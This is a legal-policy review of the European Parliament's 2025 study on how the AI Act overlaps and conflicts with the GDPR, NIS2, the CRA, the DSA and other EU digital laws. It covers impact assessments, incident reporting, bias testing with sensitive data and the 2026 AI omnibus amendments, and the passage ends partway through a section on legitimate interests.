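# The European Parliament's 2025 study on how the AI Act interacts with other EU digital laws

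## The study, its questions and the laws it compares

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), adopted in June 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It joined a growing body of EU laws on personal data, online platforms, cybersecurity and product safety, many of which apply to the same companies and software. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025) examines how the AI Act interacts with these laws.

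The European Parliament's Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) requested the study. Hans Graux, Krzysztof Garstka and Nayana Murali of the law firm Timelex wrote it with Jonathan Cave and Maarten Botterman of the consultancy GNKS Consult. Julie Pellegrin of the research firm CSIL handled quality control. The manuscript was finished in September 2025. Parliament published it on 30 October, according to *AI Act, GDPR, DMA*, a report by the news agency Agence Europe. The study is not binding. Under its disclaimer, the opinions are the authors' own and do not necessarily represent Parliament's position. Its recommendations are meant as reflections for future policy, not as proposals for immediate action.

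The committee did not want an evaluation of the AI Act as such. It wanted to know how the Act works alongside other laws, given the aim of a competitive European AI industry. The authors turn this into three questions:

1. How do the AI Act's requirements and enforcement interact with those of other EU digital laws?
2. In what ways do overlaps and inconsistencies between these laws hold back the AI industry and the adoption of AI, across sectors and from development to use?
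3. What could the EU do to align the laws, cut needless burdens and make it easier to develop and adopt AI?

The second question is in what ways the overlaps impede industry, which presupposes that they do so more than slightly.

### The laws in scope

The AI Act regulates AI systems and models according to the risk they pose. Most of its duties fall on *providers*, meaning those who develop an AI system or model, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. *Deployers*, who use AI systems in a professional capacity, have lighter duties.

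Two of the other laws concern data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applicable since 2018, covers the processing of personal data in the public and private sectors. It applies to controllers, who decide why and how the data is processed, and to the processors who work for them. The Data Act of 2023 gives users of connected products, such as farm machines with sensors, a right to the data they generate by using them. It applies to manufacturers and other companies that hold this data, and requires cloud providers to let customers switch to a competitor.

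The Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulate online services. The DSA governs how online intermediaries, from hosting services to social networks, deal with illegal content and explain their decisions to users. It places the heaviest duties on very large platforms and search engines, which must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services. The DMA is a competition law for *gatekeepers*, large companies that the Commission has designated for a "core platform service" such as a search engine. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own services above rivals' services.

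The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security requirements for products with digital elements, both hardware and software, and places obligations on their manufacturers, importers and distributors. Its main provisions apply from December 2027. NIS2, a directive that each member state turns into national law, requires organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, banking and health, to manage their cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents.

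The study also covers the Data Governance Act on voluntary data sharing, the Cybersecurity Act on EU security certificates, and the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general framework for product safety. It leaves out other subjects, including liability for harm caused by AI, which another parliamentary committee had examined.

Since then the Commission has proposed changes to several of these laws in a package called the *digital omnibus*. One part, the *AI omnibus*, amends the AI Act and is now the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Another part, the *data omnibus*, amends the GDPR, the Data Act and related laws on data and incident reporting.

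### Why the authors expect friction

The AI Act borrows its basic pattern from EU product-safety law. Under that law, the maker of a lift or a toy checks the product against legal requirements before selling it, keeps the technical file, signs a declaration and affixes the CE mark. The Commission's impact assessment for its 2021 proposal of the Act treated AI mainly as a risky kind of product, for which the single market needed common rules.

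The duties that apply to an AI system under the Act depend on its risk tier. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four tiers. The Act bans practices in the top tier, such as social scoring. *High-risk AI systems*, the second tier, are subject to the full set of product-safety duties. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product regulated under the laws in Annex I of the Act, or if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications. Systems in the third tier, such as chatbots, are subject to disclosure duties, and the rest have no special duties under the Act.

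Graux and colleagues find five places where the Act departs from the product-safety pattern, and they trace much of the friction with other laws to these departures.

The most important one concerns fundamental rights. An engineer can test whether a lift's brake holds, but whether CV-sorting software discriminates also depends on who uses it, on which applicants and with what supervision. The study expresses doubt that the usual conformity checks can settle such matters. The GDPR already applies in this area, and Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves data protection law intact.

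The Act also departs from ordinary product law, which puts the burden of compliance on the manufacturer, by placing duties on users. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs. An employer that uses a recruitment tool is a deployer under the AI Act and typically a controller under the GDPR, with separate duties in each role.

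The legislators also added rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can be used for many tasks and which the 2021 proposal did not mention. Because these models have no fixed use, they fit none of the risk tiers, and the final Act regulates them separately. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. If training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then also evaluate the model, look for ways to make it fail, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. The DSA also uses the term "systemic risk", but for the effects of very large platforms, so a company that runs such a platform and supplies a model with systemic risk faces rules on "systemic risk" under both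 laws.

The objective of promoting innovation was also added late, during the negotiations, and was not among the objectives in the Commission's impact assessment. The AI Act pursues it through lighter rules for much open-source AI and through regulatory sandboxes, in which an authority supervises the trial of a new system. But a sandbox does not suspend the GDPR or the Data Act, so a company in one still needs a legal basis for every use of personal data.

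Finally, the Act has more supervisors than ordinary product law. It keeps that law's market surveillance authorities and adds a board of member states and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models and helps apply the Act. Data protection authorities and other bodies that protect fundamental rights also have a role.

This account explains the friction with the GDPR better than the friction with the cybersecurity laws. The AI Act and the CRA both require secure products, and both would apply to the same piece of software even if the AI Act had never mentioned fundamental rights. A later remark in the study fits such cases better: the EU wrote each law to address its own clear problem, but in relative isolation from the others. Each law even defines its own roles, with providers and deployers in the AI Act, controllers and processors in the GDPR, and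 data holders, gatekeepers or "essential entities" in the rest.

### Overlaps, inconsistencies and gaps

The study distinguishes three types of friction between the laws. An *overlap* occurs where two laws impose identical or similar duties. Some deployers, for instance, must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights under the AI Act and its effect on data protection under the GDPR. An *inconsistency* occurs where the duties diverge. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems are expected to look for bias, which may require data on health or ethnic origin, but the GDPR forbids processing such *special-category data* unless an exception applies. A *gap* occurs where neither law settles the matter. People have a right to have their personal data erased, but neither law explains how a company can do this once the data have shaped a model's internal parameters.

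An annex to the study lists 28 points of contact between the AI Act and the other laws and labels each one. Counting the labels gives this picture:

| Law | Overlap | Inconsistency | Gap | Both overlap and gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Data Act | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Data Governance Act | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DSA | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DMA | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity Act | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
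| CRA | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NIS2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New Legislative Framework | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Overlaps are the most common category, and all three inconsistencies involve the GDPR. By the study's labels, then, the AI Act often duplicates other EU digital laws but rarely diverges outright from them.

The count does not measure how serious each point is, and the labels are loose. One of the three overlaps with the Data Governance Act is really an opportunity, because licensed data intermediaries might help AI providers manage their training data. Another concerns competing authorities in a situation that the study calls hypothetical at present. The annex lists the erasure problem as a gap, while the main text describes it as "not a legislative void, but an implementation problem". The scheme helps readers find their way around the study, but it cannot support statistics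 about how badly the laws fit together.

### Method and limits

Graux and colleagues based the study on legal analysis and a review of academic and policy literature. In describing their method, they mention no interviews, no survey and no case study of a company that had to comply with several of the laws at once.

In September 2025 there was also little practice to observe. The bans had applied since February and the rules for general-purpose models since August, but the rules for high-risk systems, to which much of the study relates, were due only in August 2026 or later. Those rules still do not apply, and the AI omnibus has moved their deadlines to 2027 and 2028, according to the law firm review *EU AI Act Update* (Orrick, 2026). Most of the friction described in the study is therefore predicted from comparing the legal texts. The study acknowledges that nobody could yet evaluate the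 Act's effectiveness and that there was no definitive evidence of its impact.

The study is less careful about costs. Its introduction promises recommendations "supported by quantitative key findings", but its 102 pages, including the annex, contain no measured compliance cost in euros or working hours, and no estimate of how many companies must do the same work twice. Most of the numbers concern investment and the use of AI. For example, private AI investment in the United States reached $109.1 billion in 2024, and American institutions produced 40 notable AI models, compared with Europe's three.

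These figures show that Europe trails in AI, but not that overlapping laws are the reason. Some of them cover 2021 and 2023, before the AI Act became law. The executive summary asserts that duplicative or unclear requirements "deter uptake, delay time to market" and may weigh most on small firms. This is plausible, since small firms have fewer lawyers to share the work, but the study does not demonstrate it. The closest it comes to testimony is an open letter of July 2025 in which 45 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a delay. The study also cites a letter from 52 civil society organisations, experts and academics, who objected that there was no credible evidence for loosening the rules.

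When the European Union amended the AI Act in 2026, it too found the compliance burden heavier than expected. But it attributed this to delays in drafting technical standards and in member states' preparations for supervision. Postponing the requirements helps a company that cannot yet find out how to comply with one law, but not a company whose problem is having to comply with two.

Much of the legal analysis builds on two earlier works. The study cites Philipp Hacker's *The AI Act between Digital and Sectoral Regulations* (2024), written for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, in eleven footnotes, four of them in a single paragraph on when companies may use personal data without consent. Five more footnotes cite a 2022 paper by Bogucki and colleagues at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, which analysed the Commission's proposal two years before the final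 Act. In places the study checks that a problem from 2022 survived into the adopted text, but it does not do so for its conclusion that companies cannot in practice deliver data rights inside AI systems, for which it cites only the 2022 paper. Agreement between the study and these two works is weak confirmation because the study took part of its argument from them.

Section 3.2.9 of the study gets the law wrong on when providers may assess their own high-risk systems, a point that matters to many companies. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, the check that a product meets the legal requirements. Some providers may do this themselves, while others must pay an outside body. The section states the rule in three different ways. It first allows self-assessment for systems unconnected to a regulated product, except those for biometrics.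 It then limits self-assessment to systems that Annex III does not list. Finally, it allows self-assessment for Annex III systems too if technical standards cover all the requirements.

The 2024 wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 43*, is clearer. For points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include education, employment and access to essential services, providers must use "internal control", which involves no outside body. Under Annex VI, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and verifies the design and development process. For biometrics (point 1), the provider may choose internal control if it has applied the relevant standards or common specifications in full, and otherwise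 needs an outside body.

The study's first answer is nearly right, but its second reverses the rule. High-risk systems outside Annex III belong to regulated products, and the Act classes them as high-risk only where the product laws require an outside assessment. Read literally, the second answer allows self-assessment only for the systems least likely to qualify for it. A firm selling recruitment software that relied on this passage would budget for an outside audit that the Act does not require. The AI omnibus has since amended Article 43, but the study describes the 2024 text.

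The mistake does not affect the rest of the comparison, where the annex notes only that some high-risk systems may use self-assessment. The study also contains smaller errors. One footnote attributes the AI Act's rules on training data to the DMA, and another cites a decision on Euro-Mediterranean customs rules as the founding act of the AI Office. It is safer to check an article number in the law itself before relying on it.

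## Duties that two laws impose at once

An overlap between two laws is burdensome mainly when one organisation owes both duties and cannot use its work under one law to satisfy the other. Some of the 17 overlaps in the annex by Graux and colleagues fit this description. Others are milder because the two duties fall on different companies, or because the legislators had already let compliance with one law count towards the other.

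### Two impact assessments for one recruitment system

Article 35 GDPR requires a *data protection impact assessment* (DPIA) from any controller whose planned use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The controller describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. Article 27 of the AI Act requires a *fundamental rights impact assessment* (FRIA) from certain deployers before they first use a high-risk system. The FRIA covers how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom this will affect, what harm they may suffer, who will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if harm occurs.

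Far fewer organisations must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) than a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Article 27 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a FRIA from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and those who use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary company that buys recruitment software will usually need a DPIA but no FRIA, even though the software is high-risk. Graux and colleagues criticise the duplication for organisations that must do both assessments, but also criticise the FRIA's narrow scope as a gap in protection. Widening that scope to close the gap would extend the duplication to more companies.

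The study's example is an employer that provides public services and buys a high-risk recruitment system. If the employer is a city council, it is both deployer and controller, so it must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before using the system. It must send the FRIA results to the market surveillance authority on a completed template, according to the text on Springlex (2024). The DPIA normally stays in the council's own files. Under Article 36 GDPR, the council must consult the data protection authority only if the risk would remain high despite its safeguards.

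The provider may later change how the software ranks applicants. If the change is a substantial modification, the provider must repeat its conformity assessment. Graux and colleagues find it less clear whether and when the council must renew its DPIA and FRIA, since the council does not control the change and may not even see it. If every employer reassesses the software, they duplicate work and may reach different conclusions about the same product. If only the provider reassesses it, the employers' own assessments go out of date. According to the study, neither law settles how to divide the responsibility.

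Article 35(11) GDPR requires the controller to review the processing against its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) at least when the risk changes. Article 27(2) of the AI Act requires the deployer to update its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) if it considers any part no longer correct. As both controller and deployer, the council has both duties whatever the provider does. Article 27(2) also allows a deployer, in similar cases, to rely on an earlier FRIA or on an existing assessment by the provider, which should limit the repetition. The council's main difficulty is finding out that an update has changed the risk. A contract requiring the provider to announce and explain its changes would help more with this than a better form.

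"High risk" also has a different meaning in each law. Under the GDPR, the risk of a particular use of data is judged by how likely and how severe the harm would be, while under the AI Act, systems are classed as high-risk based on Annex I or Annex III. An AI safety component in a water supply network can be high-risk under the AI Act but need no DPIA, because it handles no personal data. A pharmacy chain that profiles its customers' purchases on a large scale would need a DPIA, although Annex III does not list that use.

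Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts systems with a listed use from the high-risk class if they pose no significant risk of harm, unless they profile people, so software that ranks applicants remains high-risk. A high-risk classification does not automatically trigger a DPIA. Graux and colleagues consider this question, which Bogucki and colleagues raised in 2022, still unaddressed. Article 26(9) partly answers it by requiring deployers to use the provider's information for their DPIA "where applicable", which implies that a DPIA is not always due.

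As a remedy, Graux and colleagues propose joint guidance and templates from the AI Office and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities. They do not recommend a single definition of high risk, which could weaken the distinct purpose of each law. Their section on the GDPR omits a rule on reusing assessments that the AI Act already contained. In the 2024 wording of Article 27(4), which Springlex reproduces, the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) "shall complement" the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) where the DPIA already meets one of the FRIA's requirements.

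That wording did not explain how to combine the two documents. The EU's AI omnibus has replaced it with a rule that the deployer may refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA in the FRIA, or copy them into it. The AI Office must design its FRIA questionnaire to allow this. The change is close to the study's remedy, but it covers only the reuse of the DPIA in the FRIA, not the reverse, and the AI Office is responsible for writing the template without the Board. When Article 27 starts to apply to recruitment systems on 2 December 2027, the council will still have to complete two assessments, but it will need to write the shared parts only once.

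### Several reports about one hospital incident

Suppose that attackers break into the software with which a hospital's emergency department decides whom to treat first. They copy patient records and tamper with the system, which then ranks a man with a heart attack as not urgent, and he suffers serious harm. Annex III lists emergency triage, so the system is high-risk. The hospital is its deployer, and a software company is its provider. Once the AI Act's rules for such systems apply, three laws will require the following reports:

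| Deadline | Law | Who reports | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | AI Act, Article 26(5) | Hospital | Provider first, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority |
| 24 hours (early warning) | NIS2, Article 23 | Hospital | National cybersecurity incident team or competent authority |
| 72 hours (fuller notification) | NIS2, Article 23 | Hospital | The same team or authority |
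| 72 hours | GDPR, Article 33 | Hospital | Data protection authority |
| Without undue delay, if the risk to patients is high | GDPR, Article 34 | Hospital | The patients |
| 15 days at most | AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | Market surveillance authority |
| One month after the 72-hour notification | NIS2, Article 23 | Hospital | The same team or authority as before |

The deadlines in hours and the 15-day deadline run from when the reporting organisation becomes aware of the incident. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the harm or probably did so, and within 15 days at the latest. The 15-day limit falls to ten days if the patient dies, and to two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

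Graux and colleagues describe a dual reporting burden under NIS2 and the AI Act, and the GDPR could add a third report. This hospital's burden is somewhat lighter because the provider writes the report required by Article 73 of the AI Act. The hospital must file full reports under NIS2 and the GDPR, but under the AI Act it only has to give prompt notice. It would also have to file the Article 73 report if it had developed the system itself or could not reach the provider. If the attackers exploited a flaw in a product covered by the CRA, the product's manufacturer, which may be the provider, must also report this within 24 hours.

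Article 73 also contains two exceptions, which the study's section on NIS2 does not discuss. If the triage software is a medical device, the provider reports harm to the patient through the separate system for such devices, and must report under the AI Act only if the incident breached EU law that protects fundamental rights. The same limit applies to Annex III systems if the provider has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law. Article 73 does not name these laws, so a provider cannot tell from the text whether NIS2 is one of them.

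The study's annex predicts that, because the deadlines differ, cybersecurity teams would hear of an incident sooner, while market surveillance authorities would hear later but might receive more detail. It recommends that the authorities cooperate to reduce the burden and ensure that they all have the same information. The recitals of the AI omnibus mention no change to Article 73. Because the high-risk rules are postponed, nobody yet has to file an Article 73 report on a triage system, but the postponement does not affect the hospital's duties under NIS2 and the GDPR.

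The data omnibus would create a *single entry point*, an online portal run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, for reporting incidents under several EU laws. The hospital would submit its NIS2 and GDPR reports there, and the portal would pass them to the authorities that receive them now. In *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for Parliament's internal market committee, Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026) list streamlined reporting among the measures that can remove duplication without changing people's rights. They also record doubts about whether ENISA would have the resources, and about how much a portal can achieve while each law keeps its own definitions and thresholds for a reportable incident.

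These doubts are justified in the hospital's case, because its staff would still have to decide separately whether the incident was "significant" under NIS2 and whether it was a reportable data breach. The Commission's proposal would also extend the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours and require a report to the authority only for breaches likely to cause a high risk. That would reduce the number of reports but widen the gap between the GDPR and NIS2 deadlines. The data omnibus would not amend the AI Act, so the provider's Article 73 report would remain outside the portal, and the overlap between the AI Act and NIS2 that the study singles out would remain.

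### Cybersecurity requirements that count twice

For cybersecurity, the legislators had addressed the main overlap before the study appeared. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. They must withstand attacks peculiar to AI, such as *data poisoning*, in which someone corrupts the data that a model learns from. Many AI systems are also products with digital elements and so fall under the CRA. Under Article 12 CRA, a high-risk AI system within the scope of both laws counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements on three conditions:

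1. The product has the security properties listed in Part I of the CRA's Annex I.
2. The manufacturer's processes for finding and fixing vulnerabilities comply with Part II of that annex.
3. The manufacturer's signed declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

The third condition limits the work saved. The CRA's annex does not mention data poisoning, so a manufacturer that only works through the annex's list has not shown that its system can resist such an attack. The presumption also does not cover accuracy or robustness. The main benefit is that the manufacturer can prove its product's security once, in one set of documents.

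The European Union has now repeated this rule in the AI Act, as Article 42(3). According to the recitals, the purpose is to make the link between the two laws more visible without changing it. This helps a provider that reads only the AI Act, but it adds no relief. Article 42 already contained a similar presumption for systems with an EU cybersecurity certificate. Graux and colleagues doubt the value of that earlier presumption, because no certification scheme for AI existed and a provider with a certificate would still have to complete the rest of the conformity assessment.

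As a rule, a high-risk AI system covered by both the AI Act and the CRA goes through the AI Act's assessment procedure. For recruitment software that a customer installs, this means the provider checks compliance itself, which the Act calls internal control. Graux and colleagues note an exception for products that the CRA classes as "important" or "critical", which must follow its stricter procedures. The exception in Article 12(3) CRA is narrower than they describe, because it applies only where the AI Act would allow internal control, and it brings in the CRA's procedure only for the cybersecurity requirements. For example, if network management software, which the CRA lists as an important product, is also a high-risk safety component of critical digital infrastructure, its maker may need an outside body to assess the cybersecurity requirements while checking the rest itself.

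For AI in a product covered by Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, such as a lift, the provider instead follows the procedure in the product law and includes the AI Act's requirements in it. Under Article 43(3), a high-risk AI component does not in itself oblige the manufacturer to use an outside body. If the product law lets manufacturers who apply harmonised standards do without one, they can still do so, provided they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

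Products that combine AI with other parts are less straightforward. Graux and colleagues see no particular problem if one company makes the whole product, since one assessment can cover everything. If the company buys the AI component from a supplier, it may consider the supplier's assessment in its own checks under the CRA, but the study does not specify how far it may rely on that assessment. If a company builds an AI component into its own product and later sells the component separately, it may have to assess it again under the AI Act.

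Monitoring after sale also differs, because the AI Act covers only the high-risk AI system, while the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers the whole product. A fault introduced while training a model may cause harm much later and in another part of the product, which no one could have foreseen during the original assessment. The study recommends guidance on such hybrid products and a single template for the documents both laws require.

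Another difficulty in the annex is that some AI products are not high-risk but still need an assessment under the CRA. Only one of the two laws requires an assessment in this case, so the duties are not duplicated. Hybrid products do need guidance, and there is still time to provide it because the AI Act's rules for Annex III systems start to apply on 2 December 2027 and the CRA's main provisions on 11 December 2027. The AI omnibus instructs the Commission to request standards for joint compliance with the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I, but the CRA is not one of those laws.

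### Systemic risk and AI-generated content on large platforms

The DSA and the AI Act both have rules on "systemic risk", the DSA for online services and the AI Act for general-purpose AI models. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year these companies must examine the risks that arise from the design, functioning and use of their service, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, and take measures against them. Article 55 of the AI Act covers risks from the development, sale or use of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, regardless of which service uses the model.

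Graux and colleagues call the overlap between these duties "very narrow". A platform that only uses another company's AI system is a deployer, and the AI Act places these duties on providers. A platform that develops its own system has a provider's duties, but its system is rarely high-risk, because the high-risk list generally leaves out online shopping and search. A company that runs a social network and separately sells access to a powerful model has duties under both laws, but for two different services. The overlap therefore mainly concerns companies that combine a platform and a powerful model in a single service, which the study considers possible but less common at present.

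Their example is Google Search, which displays answers written by Google's model Gemini. They argue that this does not automatically make Google the provider of a general-purpose model, because Google itself uses the model. But under Recital 97 of the AI Act, if a company builds its own model into its own AI system and makes that system available on the market, the model should count as placed on the market, and the duties for models continue to apply. On that reading, a search engine that answers questions with its owner's model falls under both laws. The overlap affects few companies, but they are among the largest, and putting such models into search engines is no longer unusual.

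Recital 118 of the AI Act addresses this situation, but the study paraphrases it incorrectly. Under the recital, a platform that has embedded an AI model in its service and manages the risks under the DSA is presumed to have met the corresponding duties under the AI Act. The presumption ends if significant systemic risks emerge in the model that the DSA does not cover. The study instead refers to risks "not covered by AI Act", which reverses the exception. The exception is meant for risks that a DSA assessment would miss. For instance, an assessment of a search engine may examine false answers about an election but not whether the underlying model can help someone plan a cyberattack. The provider would still have to assess that danger under Article 55.

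The study also cites Article 9(10) of the AI Act, which lets companies combine their risk management under different laws. But that provision covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models, so it does not help in the one case where Graux and colleagues expect a real overlap. They recommend guidance on when risk management under the DSA is enough for general-purpose models.

The European Union has since partly addressed this overlap in recital 32 of the AI omnibus. If an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, or qualifies as one itself, the DSA's risk assessment, risk reduction and audit are the "first point of entry" for assessing it. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The recital does not specify which risks of the underlying model need a separate assessment. It also only helps interpret the law and does not create a rule of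 its own.

The AI Act and DSA rules on marking AI-generated content complement each other more than the term "overlap" suggests. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form, and requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. Article 35(1)(k) DSA lists prominent labels for deceptively realistic content among the measures by which very large platforms can reduce risk. The provider adds a hidden mark when its system creates a video, and the platform can use that mark to show viewers a label. Graux and colleagues see an overlap if one company does both, and otherwise a need for the two companies to cooperate technically. The case with two companies is harder because, if the platform's software cannot read the mark or deletes it during upload, viewers see no label even though both companies may have done their part.

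The study therefore recommends harmonised marking schemes under the two laws. The AI Act's revised Article 50(7) supports this only indirectly. The Commission is to encourage codes of practice on detecting, marking and labelling AI-generated content, and may set common rules if it finds a code inadequate, but these rules would implement the AI Act, not the DSA. The AI Act's transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Generative systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

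### Overlaps already eased and overlaps left open

The legislators had eased three of these overlaps before the study appeared. They had linked the fundamental rights impact assessment to the data protection impact assessment, let compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act count towards the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, and presumed in recital 118 that risk management under the Digital Services Act would normally be enough for AI embedded in large platforms. The AI omnibus made the link between the two assessments usable, repeated the cybersecurity rule and built on the presumption about platforms. Guidance can settle most of the remaining questions about these overlaps, such as how far a manufacturer may rely on a supplier's assessment.

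Incident reporting is the main unresolved overlap. Graux and colleagues point out that the AI Act does not expressly refer to NIS2, although hospitals, banks and other organisations under that directive are likely to use high-risk AI. Guidance can do less here because the laws themselves set the deadlines and recipients. Adding reports under Article 73 of the AI Act to the proposed portal would at least spare companies a separate submission, but legislators would have to write that into the law.

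## Conflicting rules and unanswered questions

A company with similar duties under two laws can satisfy both by doing the work twice, but extra work does not help if one law calls for what the other forbids, or if neither makes clear what the company must do.

### Testing a hiring system for ethnic bias

Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants, and an employer notices that few applicants from ethnic minorities reach the shortlist. The software does not use ethnic origin, but a postcode or school may act as a proxy for it. To find out, the firm needs to know the ethnic origin of a sample of applicants. It can then compare how often each group reaches the shortlist and check whether the factors the software uses predict ethnicity.

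Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, illustrates the problem with an agency that uses students' type of education, age and distance from their parents' home to look for fraud. These factors don't include ethnicity but could be proxies for it, which can only be checked with ethnicity data. In the real Dutch audit behind the example, the auditors had no ethnicity data and tested for bias against other groups instead.

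Age and sex are not special-category data, so the hiring firm can test for bias on those grounds without an exception from Article 9 GDPR. For ethnic origin, the argument of Graux and colleagues has four steps:

1. Article 9 GDPR forbids the firm to process data on ethnic origin unless an exception in Article 9(2) applies.
2. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their datasets and correct it. Article 10(5), in the 2024 wording, allows them to use special-category data for this where strictly necessary.
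3. Article 10(5) does not create a legal basis of its own under the GDPR.
4. Recital 70 of the AI Act refers to the exception for "substantial public interest" in Article 9(2)(g) GDPR. But that exception requires an EU or national law that sets the conditions, and a recital is not enough.

The firm would then have to find bias with data it is not allowed to use. It could ask applicants for explicit consent, but people who want a job may not feel free to refuse, which can make their consent invalid.

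The fourth step is weak because the AI Act is itself an EU law. Article 9(2)(g) GDPR requires such a law to be proportionate, respect the essence of data protection and contain specific safeguards. Van Bekkum argues that Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which lists safeguards, is such a law. Recital 70, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 70*, supports this reading because it states that providers should be able to process the data "as a matter of substantial public interest". Graux and colleagues list van Bekkum's paper in their references but do not mention that it contradicts them.

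Other sources raised similar doubts. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), Parliament's in-house research department, also wrote that companies must respect the grounds in Article 9 GDPR, such as explicit consent. *Special category data and bias monitoring under the new EU AI Act*, a page by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, called the legal basis unclear, though it discussed a draft of the Act. The study also wrongly describes deployers as caught between the AI Act and the GDPR. The 2024 text of the Act gave providers both the duty to look for bias and the permission to use sensitive data.

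The AI omnibus has largely settled the dispute in van Bekkum's favour. In recital 9, the European Union states that the AI Act "provides a legal basis" for providers of high-risk systems to process such data, and links it to Article 9(2)(g) GDPR. A recital does not bind courts, but this one records what the legislators meant. The rule itself is now in a new Article 4a, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*. For the hiring firm, its six conditions would mean roughly the following:

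| Condition in Article 4a(1) | What the hiring firm must do |
|---|---|
| (a) No other data would be effective | Show that synthetic or anonymised data cannot reveal the bias |
| (b) Limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security | Pseudonymise the sample and keep it out of other projects |
| (c) Controlled access | Restrict the sample to authorised staff who are bound to confidentiality, and document who opens it |
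| (d) No access for other parties | Keep the sample from the employer and other customers |
| (e) Deletion | Delete the sample once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends |
| (f) Records | Write down why it needed this data and why other data would not do |

Condition (a) is easier to meet than it looks. Public statistics on ethnicity by postcode describe an area's residents, who may differ from the firm's applicants. Synthetic data is useful only if it resembles real applicants, so the firm may need a real sample to generate it.

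Condition (d) is more of a problem. Article 4a(2) now also lets deployers test for bias under the same conditions, so the employer can collect ethnicity data from applicants and test the software itself. But on a strict reading of condition (d), the employer may not pass that data to the firm that has the model and could repair it.

Article 4a(2) also covers providers and deployers of AI systems and models that are not high-risk. The study, following Hacker, had criticised the old rule for not extending to generative AI, and the new paragraph closes that gap. The paragraph permits testing but does not require it.

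Every use of personal data needs a legal basis under Article 6 GDPR, in addition to meeting any conditions under Article 9. For providers of high-risk systems, van Bekkum considers the most plausible basis to be the legal obligation in Article 10 of the AI Act to look for bias. But that obligation does not yet apply to hiring systems, and companies that test voluntarily under Article 4a(2) are not subject to it. Private companies without this obligation will probably have to rely on their legitimate interests.

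In January 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions, asked the legislators to limit the wider permission to processing that is strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported. The final deal restored that test, according to Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*. The European Disability Forum still objects that companies can now use sensitive data without the person's consent, according to the European Platform for Rehabilitation's *European Parliament adopts AI Act Simplification Position*. *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, sets out a further objection that storing such data always carries risks, while the techniques for removing discrimination from AI are still immature.

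Graux and colleagues proposed joint guidance from the Board and the AI Office on how to use the public-interest exception. If their reading of Article 10(5) had been right, guidance would not have been enough, because regulators cannot create an exception to Article 9 GDPR. Such guidance would be more useful now, since the AI Act does not define "bias" and companies do not yet know which tests count as strictly necessary.

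### Legitimate interests and the AI Act

Article 6(1)(f) GDPR allows a controller to process personal data without consent if the controller or a third party has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The last condition is called the *balancing test*. If the hiring firm wants to train its software on old job applications, its interest is a better product. It must then ask whether fewer applications would be enough, and whether the applicants could have expected this use of their data.

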